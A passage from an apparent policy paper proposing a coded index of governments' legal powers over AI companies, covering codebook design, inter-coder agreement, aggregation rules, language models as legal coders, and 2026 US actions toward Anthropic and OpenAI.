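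*Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship, set the standard for a fair procedure. It requires the censor to decide quickly, go to court promptly to defend a refusal, and carry the burden of proof. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic gave no reasons and set no deadline for deciding on a license, so it would probably fail that test if the test applied.

First Amendment protection applies only if releasing a model counts as speech. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required a license to publish his encryption software. A federal appeals court ruled for him because programmers use source code to exchange ideas, but it later withdrew the opinion, so it is not binding precedent. Mark and Scher, who favor restrictions on dangerous models, conclude that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, but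 not weights, which are instructions to a machine. A developer would dispute this distinction by arguing that a model's function is to produce language.

A model's answers might be speech even if its weights are not. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment protects text that people use a model to write, and courts also recognize a right to receive information. Users cut off from a model could therefore have a claim of their own. The government would reply that it is restricting what the model can do, such as breaking into computers, not the ideas it expresses. Courts have accepted similar arguments. In 2001, an appeals court upheld an order against posting software that unlocked DVDs, even though it agreed that the code was partly speech.

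An order to rewrite a model could be challenged as compelled speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court indicated that a social media company expresses itself when it chooses which posts to show. Anthropic could argue that it does the same when it chooses what Claude will refuse to do. But Justice Barrett asked in a separate opinion whether the First Amendment still protects such choices when a company leaves them to an AI system. Whether an order is constitutional may also depend on what it requires. Forcing a model to praise the president would clearly violate the First Amendment, while removing a model's refusal to help select military targets looks more like changing how a product works.

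Britain and Australia protect speech less strongly than the United States does. Britain's Human Rights Act allows proportionate limits on expression for national security, while Australia's constitution protects only political communication, and only implicitly. China's constitution provides for freedom of speech, but Chinese courts do not strike down laws for violating it, and developers must meet official content rules before offering a chatbot to the public.

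## Turning laws into coded answers

To compare laws across countries, coders need to ask the same questions about each law and follow the same rules for answering them. The indicator's basic unit would be one legal provision in one country in one year. A provision is usually a single section or article, because two parts of the same act can grant different powers under different conditions. Coders would quote the words that support each answer so that others could check it.

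| Field | What the coder records |
|---|---|
| Power | Compelled supply, compelled assistance, cut-off, takeover or special share |
| Reach | A level from 0 to 3, entered twice: what the text clearly allows, and the most a lawyer could seriously argue for |
| Coverage | Yes, no or unsettled, for models (including weights), hosted services, facilities (including chips) and staff |
| Trigger | None, an official's finding, a declared emergency or war; how specific the condition is; who judges whether it holds |
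| Restraints | Separate answers on who declares, who approves, how long each use may last, court review, compensation, publicity and expiry |
| Penalty | The largest fine and the longest prison sentence for refusing |
| Dates | The first and last days on which the provision was in force |
| Past use | Never, threatened, used on other industries, or used on an AI company |

Past use does not affect the level of reach. A provision that grants two of the five powers gets two entries.

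### Levels of reach

For every power, Level 0 means that officials may ask, but a company that refuses faces no legal consequence. Australia's voluntary technical assistance requests are an example. The definitions of the higher levels vary by power.

| Power | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compelled supply | Serve the government first, on the company's usual terms | Supply an existing product on the government's terms | Supply something the company does not sell, such as its weights or a retrained model |
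| Compelled assistance | Hand over data the company already holds | Provide access, facilities or staff time | Build something new or change the model |
| Cut-off | Stop serving particular customers or countries | Stop serving a broad class of users, such as all foreigners | Withdraw the model from everyone |
| Takeover | Direct one operation, or use or take particular property | Overrule or replace the managers | Possess or own the whole business |
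| Special share | A director or other source of inside information | A veto over sales, moves or closures | A veto over top appointments or the product itself |

China's power to suspend a chatbot service would score 3 for cut-off. Australia's power to intervene in a data center after a cyber incident would score 1 for takeover, because officials can alter particular machines but cannot run the company. The levels rank demands only within a single power, so a 2 for supply is not equivalent to a 2 for takeover.

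### The Defense Production Act as an example

This is the entry for section 101(a) of the DPA, the core of Title I, for the United States in 2026.

| Field | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Compelled supply | The president can put government orders first, require companies to accept them, and allocate services |
| Clear reach | 1 | Priority on the company's usual terms is well established |
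| Arguable reach | 3 | Two federal agencies think companies must accept contracts for products they do not ordinarily make |
| Models | Unsettled | Weights may or may not count as a product or as technical information |
| Hosted services | Yes | The act covers services |
| Facilities | Yes | The definition includes nearly all buildings |
| Staff | No | The priority power excludes employment contracts |
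| Trigger | An official's finding, very general | The president deems the step "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense" |
| Who declares | Nobody | The power does not depend on an emergency |
| Who approves | Nobody outside the executive | |
| Limit on each use | None | |
| Court review | Yes | A company can ask a federal court to suspend an order |
| Compensation | Yes | The government pays about what a comparable customer would |
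| Publicity | Weak | A committee reports on Title I activity, but officials need not publish each order |
| Penalty | $10,000 and one year in prison | For willful disobedience |
| Dates | From September 1950 to December 11, 2026, with gaps in 1990–91 and 2025 | Congress may extend it again |
| Past use | Used on other industries; threatened against an AI company | Priority orders are routine, but allocation has been rare since the Korean War |

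The committee in the publicity row is an interagency body. According to the Congressional Research Service, its main legal role is to report on how the government uses Title I.

### Where two careful coders would disagree

If the codebook asked for a single level of reach, one coder might enter 1 for the DPA because the regulations let a company insist on its regular terms of sale, while another might enter 2 because the statute lets the president allocate services on whatever conditions he thinks necessary. Rozenshtein describes the same dispute over whether the government can demand Claude without its usage restrictions.

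Recording both the level of power a law clearly grants and the level it arguably grants lets two coders give the same pair of answers. "Arguable" needs its own test, or it will expand to cover any reading a lawyer can devise. A reading could reasonably count as arguable if a court, a government agency or a published legal analysis has adopted it or treated it as an open question.

Coders might also disagree about how much regulations matter. They should count a regulation as a firm limit only if the officials who want to use the power cannot waive it. The Commerce Department can override a company's right to refuse an order, so that right does not lower the arguable level.

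Published readings of the trigger conflict, even though it looks simple. The Congressional Research Service describes the findings about scarcity and hardship as conditions on Title I as a whole, although in the U.S. Code they limit only control of the civilian market. A coder who worked from the summary would record a much stricter trigger than one who read the Code. Coders should use summaries to find the law and then code from its text.

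Two coders could also divide the act differently. If one made separate entries for priority orders and allocation, the United States would appear to have more powers. The simplest rule is to split a provision only where the trigger changes. Priority orders and allocation share a trigger, so they get one entry, while control of the civilian market has a different trigger and gets its own.

### Rules for hard cases

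Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law, which imposes a general duty to support intelligence work, is a good test of how to code a vague duty. The law sets no penalty for failing to help, so the article's clear reach is 0. The FCC saw no limit on the kind of help the article covers, so its arguable reach is 3. Averaging the two would give 1.5, a moderate power that neither side of the Huawei dispute thinks the article grants. The codebook should keep both numbers, because the gap between them shows how unclear the text is.

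Coders can score only the rules they can read, but they should flag secret rules they know exist. Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act let the FBI obtain records relevant to a terrorism investigation. From 2006 the surveillance court secretly accepted that this covered the records of nearly all Americans' phone calls, which the public learned only in 2013. A coder working in 2012 would have recorded a much narrower power. When a secret rule becomes public, coders should correct the earlier years and keep the old version of the data for comparison. A secret order under a public law, like the British notice to Apple, changes only the past-use field.

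A law written before AI should not score lower because it doesn't mention AI. Coders should answer "yes" if the item fits the law's own definitions, and "unsettled" if the fit depends on an analogy. Australia's Defence Act 1903 covers "any goods", so the answer is "yes" for chips, "no" for hosted services and "unsettled" for model weights. After the US Supreme Court's 2026 tariff ruling, if officials have never tried to use a law's general wording in a particular way, that use should count only toward the arguable level.

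Coders need exact dates for each provision, because an act can remain in force after some of its powers have lapsed. A coder who recorded only that the DPA was in force would wrongly record that the United States still has the requisition power that Congress let lapse in 1953.

The DPA also lapsed for about six weeks in 2025, so Title I was in force for roughly 88% of that year. According to *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*, a note by the law firm Haynes Boone, agencies could not sign new rated contracts or add ratings to unrated ones during the lapse, but they could arguably still place rated orders under rated contracts they had already awarded. An AI developer with such a contract might therefore have received a binding order in October 2025.

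Each yearly entry should give the legal position on December 31 and the share of the year the law was in force. The December 31 position for 2026 is not yet known, because the DPA will expire on December 11 unless Congress acts. At the end of November, Congress was negotiating another stopgap funding law, which could run to February or March (Trapnell 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). That law might extend the DPA, as the last stopgap did.

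Coders should record a gap in a law's authority even if the legislature later backdates the renewal. Congress backdated its 1991 renewal of the Defense Production Act, but the president could not rely on the act during the Gulf War that January. He instead used section 18 of the Selective Service Act and similar laws to get priority for military orders.

A requisition law normally covers any building in the country, whoever owns it, so coders should give a foreign-owned data center the same answers as a domestic one unless the law treats them differently. Investment-screening laws do, so coders should mark them as powers over foreign-owned companies only. The state may also face an extra restraint when the owner is foreign, because many investment treaties let foreign owners take it to international arbitration over compensation.

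In a federal country, coders should make separate entries for national and state laws and record where each applies. The Texas law on disconnecting data centers would then be listed as a Texas power, next to the state's share of the country's AI data centers. Coding all fifty American states would be expensive, so a first edition could cover only those that host frontier developers or the largest clusters. A European Union regulation can apply in all 27 member countries, so coders should enter it once and note whether the Commission or a national authority gives the orders.

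Coders should work from the text that has legal force. Official English translations of Chinese laws are usually for reference only, and the choice of translation can change the score. For example, the clear reach of article 14 of the National Intelligence Law is 0 if its verb means "request" but at least 1 if it means "require". One of the two coders for each country should be a lawyer who reads the original language.

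### The investor-protection index

Economists have learned how badly legal coding can go wrong. In *Law and Finance* (1998), Rafael La Porta and three co-authors scored how well 49 countries' laws protected shareholders against company directors. Their "antidirector rights index" gave a country one point for each of six rules it had, such as letting shareholders vote by mail. Common-law countries, whose legal systems derive from England's, averaged 4 points, and French civil-law countries averaged 2.33. Other researchers used the index in more than a hundred articles.

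In *'Law and Finance' Revisited* (2008), Harvard legal scholar Holger Spamann checked the scores against the laws and corrected them for 33 of the 46 countries he examined. The correlation between the original and corrected scores was only 0.53.

After the errors were corrected, the index no longer showed stronger shareholder protection in common-law countries. It also no longer supported the claims that protection predicts the size of stock markets or resilience to financial crises. A smaller number of random errors might have made the original results less clear without removing them.

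An earlier version of the work, *On the Insignificance and/or Endogeneity of La Porta et al.'s Anti-Director Rights* (2006), recoded the countries for both 1997 and 2005. Coding both years helps separate mistakes in the original data from later changes in the law.

The original questions left room for inconsistent answers. One gave a point if the law "allows" cumulative voting, which lets small shareholders pool their votes behind one candidate for the board. Many countries let companies adopt cumulative voting but do not require it. A coder who gives the point for permission will score these countries differently from one who looks for a right that shareholders can insist on. An AI codebook would have the same problem if it asked whether a law "allows" court review or compensation, so it should ask whether the company is entitled to them.

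Three of the original four economists later built a different measure with Simeon Djankov. In *The Law and Economics of Self-Dealing* (2005), they asked law firms in 72 countries about one imaginary deal. A businessman who controls two companies makes one buy trucks from the other, in which he owns a larger share. The lawyers explained which rules applied and what the other shareholders could do. The economists report that the new measure generally predicts stock market outcomes better than the old one.

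An AI indicator could use the same method alongside its codebook. Lawyers in every country would get the same scenario, such as an intelligence agency that wants to run an unreleased model on its own computers without the developer's consent. They would name the law they would use if advising the agency. This could turn up provisions that a keyword search would miss, like Britain's little-known national security notices.

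### The central bank index

In 1992 Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti published a measure of central banks' legal independence in 72 countries, covering four periods between 1950 and 1989. They used 16 narrow questions and coded only the written law, not how governments applied it. They also defined every possible answer in advance. A governor's term of more than eight years scored 1, six to eight years 0.75, five years 0.5, four years 0.25, and anything shorter 0, which leaves two coders reading the same statute little room to disagree.

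Other questions needed more judgment. If the law had no provision for dismissing the governor, the bank got the highest score on dismissal. That treats silence as protection, although a government might equally read it as permission. Anyone writing an AI codebook also has to decide how to score silence. If a requisition law doesn't mention payment, the owner may get nothing, or may be protected by the constitution, as in Australia, where it requires "just terms". Coders should check the constitution and general law before recording that a restraint is missing.

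The long periods were a weakness because a single score covered about ten years and could hide a reform made partway through. Ana Carolina Garriga later coded central bank laws year by year for 182 countries from 1970 to 2012. An AI indicator should also start with yearly entries, since Congress changed the DPA's expiry date three times between November 2025 and September 2026.

### Measuring agreement between coders

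Two people should code every provision without seeing each other's answers. The share of matching answers is a misleading measure of their agreement, because coders who guessed would also match some of the time. Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for chance matches.

Suppose two coders decide whether each of 50 provisions covers hosted services.

| | Coder B: yes | Coder B: no |
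|---|---|---|
| Coder A: yes | 10 | 6 |
| Coder A: no | 4 | 30 |

The coders agree on 40 of the 50, or 80%. Coder A answers yes 32% of the time and coder B 28% of the time. If they answered at random at those rates, they would both say yes in 0.32 × 0.28 = 9% of cases and both say no in 0.68 × 0.72 = 49%, so they would agree 58% of the time. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance: (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52.

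A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. A widely used 1977 scale by Richard Landis and Gary Koch rates 0.52 as "moderate". The communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff sets a stricter standard for his own measure, alpha, requiring at least 0.80 for firm conclusions and 0.667 for tentative ones. By that standard, 0.52 is too low, so the two coders should discuss the ten provisions they disagreed on, rewrite the question and try it on a new batch.

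Alpha suits the reach scale better than plain kappa. It can treat a disagreement between 0 and 3 as worse than one between 2 and 3, and it works with more than two coders and with missing answers.

Percent agreement and kappa can both give odd results when one answer is rare. If two coders each say yes to just one provision out of 50, and they pick different ones, they agree 96% of the time but have a kappa slightly below zero. This problem will arise because few laws clearly cover model weights, so the indicator should include the raw counts alongside both measures.

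Kappa also requires both coders to judge the same list of provisions. If one finds 12 relevant British provisions and the other finds 15, with ten in common, they have found 17 between them and agree on only 59%. Such differences are likely to cause more error than the questions themselves. High agreement can also hide a shared mistake, for instance if both coders relied on the same bad translation.

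### Language models as coders

Coding four countries by hand is manageable, but covering a hundred every year would take a large team. Lawyers at the US Department of Labor spend about six months compiling the differences between the states' unemployment insurance laws. In *AI for Statutory Simplification*, Hariri and Ho (2025) turned the department's 2023 tables into LaborBench, a test of about 3,700 questions with known answers. Giving five language models passages retrieved from a database of state laws improved their answers substantially, but the best model, a version of Google's Gemini, was still right only 68% of the time.

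One of the model's mistakes was about when a business counts as an employer. Colorado and federal law both set the threshold at 20 days in different weeks, in nearly the same words. The model answered correctly for Colorado but gave the federal threshold as 20 weeks.

Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, used 1,647 of the test's yes-or-no questions to compare two commercial products with STARA, a research tool that some of the same team had helped build. STARA splits a legal code into provisions, attaches the definitions and cross-references each depends on, and has a language model judge whether each provision is relevant. That design would suit the DPA, whose reach depends on definitions in a separate section.

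| System | Correct answers | Correct when it said yes | Share of true yes answers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saying yes every time | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% |
| STARA | 83% | 76% | 87% |
| STARA, with the answer key corrected | 92% | 94% | 89% |

The error rates were 42% for Westlaw AI, 36% for Lexis+ AI and 17% for STARA. Westlaw AI produced far too many false positives, while Lexis+ AI missed most of the relevant laws. An indicator built with Westlaw AI would therefore overstate governments' powers, and one built with Lexis+ AI would understate them.

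Many of STARA's apparent errors were cases the lawyers had missed. For example, the lawyers listed ten states with programs that let unemployed people start a business while still receiving benefits, and STARA found five more. Two of those, California and Washington, had laws authorizing a program but were not running one. People who look for active programs tend to overlook such latent powers. Correcting the answer key reduced STARA's error rate to 8%, but that figure is not comparable with those for the commercial tools because Afane and colleagues rechecked only STARA's apparent errors.

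An 8% error rate is still high for this purpose because a coder answers more than ten questions about each provision. If errors were independent, ten answers at 92% accuracy would all be right only 43% of the time.

Models may do worse when they have to name the relevant law from memory. *Place Matters* (2025) gave three models everyday legal problems and asked which law applied in different cities. All three named the same law about 40% of the time, and the same specific passage only 8% of the time. They invented a whole law in 0.5% of responses, but more often cited a section that did not exist or misdescribed what a real law required.

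Hariri and Ho tested models from 2024, and those available in late 2026 would very likely do better. But all these tests concern ordinary domestic law in English, with questions that usually have a settled answer. It is harder to code a Chinese security law whose reach is open to argument, and a model's answer may reflect the law's reputation more than its text. The coders could test for this by removing the country's name and seeing whether the answer changes.

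For now, models would be most useful for searching whole legal codes for provisions that human coders have missed, and as an additional coder whose disagreements prompt people to reread the text. A person can check a quotation from a statute in seconds but can't assess a law that nobody has found.

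## Combining the answers into a score

Many readers of an index look only at the ranking. The ranking depends on the rule that combines the coders' answers as well as on each country's laws, so a different rule can put a different country first.

### A score for each power

The indicator would give each of the five powers a score equal to its reach times its freedom from restraint. Coders would divide the level of reach by 3 to get a number from 0 to 1. Freedom from restraint also runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that officials can use the power whenever they like.

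Multiplying reach by freedom suits this step because freedom gives officials no power over a company they can't compel. If they may ask a company for anything at any time but can't make it comply, reach is 0 and freedom is 1, so the product is 0, whereas the average would be 0.5. The freedom score should never be 0, though, because officials can still use a heavily restrained power. Britain's emergency regulations are subject to nearly every kind of legal restraint, and ministers could still use them to requisition a data center.

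### How the rule picks the winner

Suppose country A scores 0.9 on one power and 0 on the other four. Perhaps its government can take over any company almost at will but has no milder way to command one. Country B scores 0.4 on all five powers.

| Rule | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| Maximum | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Chance that at least one power works: 1 − (1−p₁)(1−p₂)…(1−p₅) | 0.90 | 0.92 |

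The chance rule treats each score, p, as the probability that a power works when officials try it. Each of B's powers fails with probability 0.6, so all five fail with probability 0.6⁵, or about 0.08, which leaves a 0.92 chance that at least one works.

B's score is more than twice A's under the average and less than half of A's under the maximum. Averaging assumes that powers add up, so strength in one makes up for weakness in another. The maximum assumes that one strong power is enough. A government that can take over a developer hardly needs a right to priority service, because its own managers can arrange that. But the maximum ignores every power except the strongest, so B could repeal four of its five laws and keep the same score.

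The chance rule assumes that each power is an independent attempt with its own chance of success. But a score of 0.4 measures the wording of a law, so it does not mean that officials succeed four times in ten. The attempts would not be independent, since a court that blocks one order to a developer is more likely to block the next. The rule also gives longer lists of powers higher scores. If coders split each of B's powers into two entries of 0.4, B's score would rise from 0.92 to 0.99 with no change in its laws.

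### Matching the rule to the concept

Political scientists have had the same argument about measuring democracy. In *Trazendo de volta a mensuração*, a paper in Portuguese, Munck and Verkuilen build an index of electoral democracy from four components: the right to vote, clean elections, free elections, and whether elections fill the offices that hold state power. They multiply the four because they consider each one necessary. All Soviet citizens had the right to vote, but this did not make the country more democratic because they had no choice of candidates. Averaging the components would still have raised the Soviet Union's score. Because a single 0 makes the whole score 0, they give a component a 0 only when the evidence is convincing that it is completely absent.

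They also compared multiplication with the minimum, the geometric mean (for four components, the fourth root of their product) and the ordinary average. All four rules ranked the cases in nearly the same order, but the typical score was 0.92 under the average and 0.82 under multiplication.

That stability may not carry over to legal powers. In Munck and Verkuilen's data, the components moved together closely between 1960 and 1985, when authoritarian regimes tended to suppress all of them at once. Aggregation rules disagree most when components diverge, and a country can easily have a strong surveillance law but no power to demand a product. Even for democracy indices, *Should We Care (More) About Data Aggregation* (2019) found that the choice of formula significantly changed regression results, because the formulas disagreed systematically about the most and least democratic regimes.

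The political scientist Gary Goertz approaches the problem through substitutability, or how far more of one component can make up for less of another. His *Social Science Concepts and Measurement* has a chapter on it. His *Exercises for Large-N Qualitative Analysis (LNQA)* (2022), a collection of teaching problems, ranks the common rules for combining components from strictest to most generous: the minimum, the geometric mean, the average, the quadratic mean and the maximum. The quadratic mean squares the scores, averages them and takes the square root.

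Country B gets 0.40 under all of these rules because its five scores are equal. Country A gets 0 under the minimum and the geometric mean, 0.18 under the average, 0.40 under the quadratic mean and 0.90 under the maximum. An index-maker could therefore rank either country first, or make them tie, by choosing a different rule and without changing any codes.

Goertz wants the theory behind a measure to determine its formula. One of his exercises concerns Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project at the University of Gothenburg in which thousands of experts rate countries. V-Dem calls elections indispensable to democracy, yet its diagram joins elections to the other components with plus signs, and its founders suggest averaging the indices. Goertz answers that if elections are necessary, V-Dem should multiply the components. V-Dem's own electoral index compromises by averaging an additive version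 and a multiplicative one, both listed in V-Dem (2021).

Munck, Møller and Skaaning distinguish reflective from formative indices in *Conceptualization and Measurement*. In a reflective index, the indicators are effects of one underlying trait, so they should rise and fall together, and dropping one changes little. Their example is a modernization index that includes school enrollment, life expectancy and radios per person. In a formative index, the components make up the concept, so dropping one changes its meaning. Legal power over AI companies is formative, since an index without takeover would measure something else. It would therefore be a mistake to use another common method, which weights components statistically by how closely they move together.

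None of the five powers is necessary, so multiplying their scores would be wrong too. Country A would score 0 even though its government could take over any developer. The powers can partly replace each other. Commerce got a retrained filter from Anthropic by using a power to cut off access, but that power would not have given the Pentagon a copy of the model.

No single formula fits that pattern, and the best choice depends on what the reader is worried about. The maximum is most useful to someone who fears a coup, because misusing one strong power may be enough to carry it out. Someone who wants to know whether a government could withdraw a dangerous model needs only the cut-off score.

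### How V-Dem handles disagreement

Even with a good formula, the score depends on the codes that go into it, and coders will disagree about some of them. *The V–Dem Measurement Model* (Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues, 2026) explains how V-Dem turns conflicting ratings into one estimate with a margin of uncertainty. About five experts independently rate each country each year. For example, they rate freedom from political killings on a scale from 0 ("not respected by public authorities") to 4 ("fully respected").

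The model assumes that each country has a true value on a continuous scale, which nobody can observe. Each expert perceives that value with some error, then compares the perception with personal cutoffs to choose a rating. Two experts can therefore see a case the same way and rate it differently. Suppose two lawyers place a law at 0.6 on the hidden scale. If one starts using "level 2" at 0.5 and the other at 0.7, the first rates the law 2 and the second rates it 1.

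The probability that an expert gives a particular rating is F((upper cutoff − z)/σ) − F((lower cutoff − z)/σ), where z is the true value, σ is the typical size of the expert's errors, and F is the cumulative normal distribution. If z is 0.6, the cutoffs for level 2 are 0.5 and 1.5, and σ is 0.5, the expert chooses level 2 about 54% of the time, a lower level 42% of the time and a higher level 4% of the time. A careless expert with a σ of 2 would choose level 2 only 19% of the time.

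The model uses all the ratings to estimate the true values, the cutoffs and the size of each expert's errors. It gives more weight to experts whose ratings track the estimated values closely. For each case it simulates 1,800 plausible values, and V-Dem publishes the median with an interval that contains 68% of them. V-Dem's *Methodology* treats a difference between two estimates as real when their intervals do not overlap.

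In the Dutch ratings on political killings, the simple averages had such wide margins of error that the range for the years of Nazi occupation overlapped with the range for every other period. The model clearly separated the occupation from the rest.

Most experts rate only one country, which makes it hard to tell a strict expert from a badly governed country. V-Dem recruits some experts to rate a second country, and asks experts to rate vignettes, which are short descriptions of invented cases with no country name. An AI indicator could use vignettes too, by giving every lawyer the same invented statutes, such as one that lets a minister requisition "any article" in an emergency.

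The model would help most with questions about a provision's reach on which careful lawyers disagree. It would add little to questions the text plainly answers, such as an expiry date. V-Dem has research assistants code directly observable facts. Two coders per provision would also be too few to estimate any coder's cutoffs well.

V-Dem counts any stretch of years in which no expert changes a rating as one observation, a method worth copying. If each year counted separately, a statute that stayed the same for twenty years would produce twenty identical pairs of codes and make the coders look far more reliable than they are.

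The model largely assumes that experts are right on average after adjusting for their different cutoffs. If they all made the same mistake, the model would produce a narrow interval around the wrong value.

### Four countries, for illustration

The scores below illustrate how the method works, not how the countries really rank. They come from one coder's reading of the laws described so far. Each power's score uses one provision, usually the highest-scoring, and the level of reach is what its text clearly allows.

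Freedom from restraint starts at 1 and falls by 0.2 for each of four restraints, so it never drops below 0.2:

- a condition, such as an emergency, a violation of the law or a foreign purchase;
- approval by a legislature or a judge, either of the order or of the emergency behind it;
- a time limit of a year or less on each use;
- review by a court, even if the grounds are narrow.

| Power | Country | Provision | Reach | Restraints |
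|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply | US | Defense Production Act, Title I | 1 | Court |
| | China | National Defense Mobilization Law | 3 | Condition, approval |
| | UK | Civil Contingencies Act | 2 | All four |
| | Australia | No clear power over models | 0 | |
| Assistance | US | Individual surveillance order (FISA) | 2 | Approval, time limit, court |
| | China | Cybersecurity Law | 2 | None |
| | UK | Technical capability notice | 3 | Approval, court |
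| | Australia | Technical capability notice | 3 | Time limit, court |
| Cut-off | US | Export control letter | 1 | Court |
| | China | 2023 measures on generative AI | 3 | Condition, court |
| | UK | Export control notice | 1 | Court |
| | Australia | Weapons of Mass Destruction Act | 1 | Court |
| Takeover | US | Federal Power Act, section 202(c) | 1 | Condition, time limit, court |
| | China | National Intelligence Law, article 17 | 1 | None |
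| | UK | National Security and Investment Act | 2 | Condition, court |
| | Australia | Defence Act, section 67 | 1 | Court |
| Special share | US | Defense Production Act, section 721 | 2 | Condition, court |
| | China | 2017 rule on online news | 1 | Condition, court |
| | UK | National Security and Investment Act | 1 | Condition, court |
| | Australia | Foreign investment review | 1 | Condition, court |

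Some of these codes need explaining. Australia's Defence Act appears under takeover, not supply, because it lets the government obtain chips but gives it no clear right to a model. On paper, a Chinese company can sue a regulator that suspends its chatbot, but it probably can't sue a security agency that asks for its help. The American takeover score would be much higher if section 18 of the Selective Service Act clearly covered AI developers.

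The next table gives the results. The second column of numbers shows them after changing only the code for the reach of Title I of the Defense Production Act, from the clear level of 1 to the arguable level of 3, which would cover a retrained model.

| | US | US, Title I at level 3 | China | UK | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply | 0.27 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Assistance | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
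| Cut-off | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Takeover | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| Special share | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| **Average** | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| **Maximum** | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| **Chance rule** | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.83 |

On the clear readings, China comes first under every rule. The United States ties with Australia for last place under the average and is alone in last place under the other two rules. With the disputed code, the United States moves up to second under the average and the chance rule, and to first under the maximum. If coders chose level 2, which would cover the Pentagon's demand for Claude without usage restrictions, the United States would tie with Britain under the average.

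Raising only the American code is unfair, because an "arguable" ranking has to use the arguable level for every country. If coders also accepted the FCC's broad reading of article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law, China would score 1.0 for assistance and again lead under every rule.

If Title I expires on December 11, the American score for supply drops to 0 and the average drops to 0.21, below Australia's.

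Subtracting 0.2 for every restraint is also a crude assumption. China's 0.60 for supply depends on a national mobilization, which is a far bigger obstacle in peacetime than a company's right to sue. Without the mobilization provision, China's average would be 0.36.

Munck and Verkuilen tested their index by simulating coders who leaned high or low. Even under generous assumptions, they estimated an error of about 0.07 in either direction for scores near the middle of the scale, and they warned against ranking countries on small differences. Britain and Australia are 0.05 apart when the answers are averaged. The illustrative codes have been checked much less than Munck and Verkuilen's, so that gap is not evidence that the two countries differ.

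### One number or five

Governments with the same average score can hold different powers. The United States and Australia both average 0.27. Australia can make a company build something new for investigators but has no clear power to make it supply a model. The United States has some power of every kind and scores highest on special shares.

A five-part profile keeps those differences visible. Someone who wants to know which governments could withdraw a chatbot can read the cut-off row, where China scores 0.60 and the other three score 0.27. A committee of the US National Academies similarly concluded that, for democracy, separate measures of different parts of a political system would be more useful than the existing indicators.

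A profile doesn't produce a ranking, though, and people will want one. If the publisher offers no total, journalists will probably average the five numbers themselves. The indicator should therefore lead with the profile and publish a summary score beside it, stating the rule for combining the numbers and giving a range instead of a single figure. For the United States, the Title I dispute alone would produce averages from 0.27 to 0.37, and including the other disputed readings would widen that range.

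A legal score also needs to be read alongside a measure of how much AI a country has, because a government with a score of 0.9 and no developers or AI data centers could command almost nothing. Australia and the United States tie under the average, but an American order could bind companies that train the world's strongest models, while Australia has few developers to command.

Multiplying legal power by capability would be a mistake, because a country's score would then rise whenever a local company trained a better model, even if the law stayed the same. A chart with one measure on each axis would avoid this. The capability axis could use the number of frontier developers based in the country and the quantity of AI chips in its data centers.

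## Whether the score would match what governments can do

A score based on legal texts can be too low, because a government may get results that coders wouldn't predict from its laws. It can also be too high, because a law that looks broad may fail when officials try to use it.

### Powers the coders would have missed

Suppose a coder had scored American export law at the end of 2025. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have put model weights on the list of controlled items, but Commerce rescinded it in May 2025, as Harvard Law Review notes. Under Commerce's advisory opinions, remote use of cloud software was not an export. The coder would probably have entered 1 for cut-off, since Commerce could at least stop dealings with particular customers abroad, and would have had no reason to score the arguable reading much higher. Six months later, Commerce used the same law to make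 Anthropic withdraw two models from everyone. Rozenshtein calls it the first time the government had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

Agencies also change their minds about what an old statute allows. In November 2026 Commerce, without waiting for Congress, issued an interim rule that requires licenses for exports of advanced chips to data centers anywhere in the world that may provide computing power to Chinese companies. Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, explained in Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use* that Commerce had considered regulating computing power in the mid-2000s, but its own lawyers had concluded that it lacked the authority.

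The codebook's test for an arguable reading would not have caught the June letter, because it relies on what courts, agencies and legal analysts have already published, which rarely covers novel uses of a law. The index could give a panel of former government lawyers a goal, such as taking a hosted model offline, and ask them to draft the most aggressive order they would defend in court. Some of their orders would be far-fetched, so the index should report the results in a separate column.

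### The voluntary framework

Governments can also get companies to cooperate without issuing an order. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's AI testing center examine their models before release, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated similar deals, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, though no law required any of them to do so.

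On June 2 President Trump signed an executive order asking developers of the most capable models to give the government up to 30 days of access before anyone else outside the company, down from 90 days in an earlier draft (Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*). The National Security Agency would use a classified benchmark to decide which models qualified. Officials would then help each developer choose the "trusted partners" that would get the model next.

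Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order does not define a trusted partner or set a date by which the public must get access. In principle, a model could stay with the government and a few favored companies indefinitely. The order also invokes no statute and disclaims any intention to create a licensing requirement.

The export letter to Anthropic came ten days later. On June 26 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government, and said officials had asked for the limit. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". The company also said it did not think such a process "should become the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

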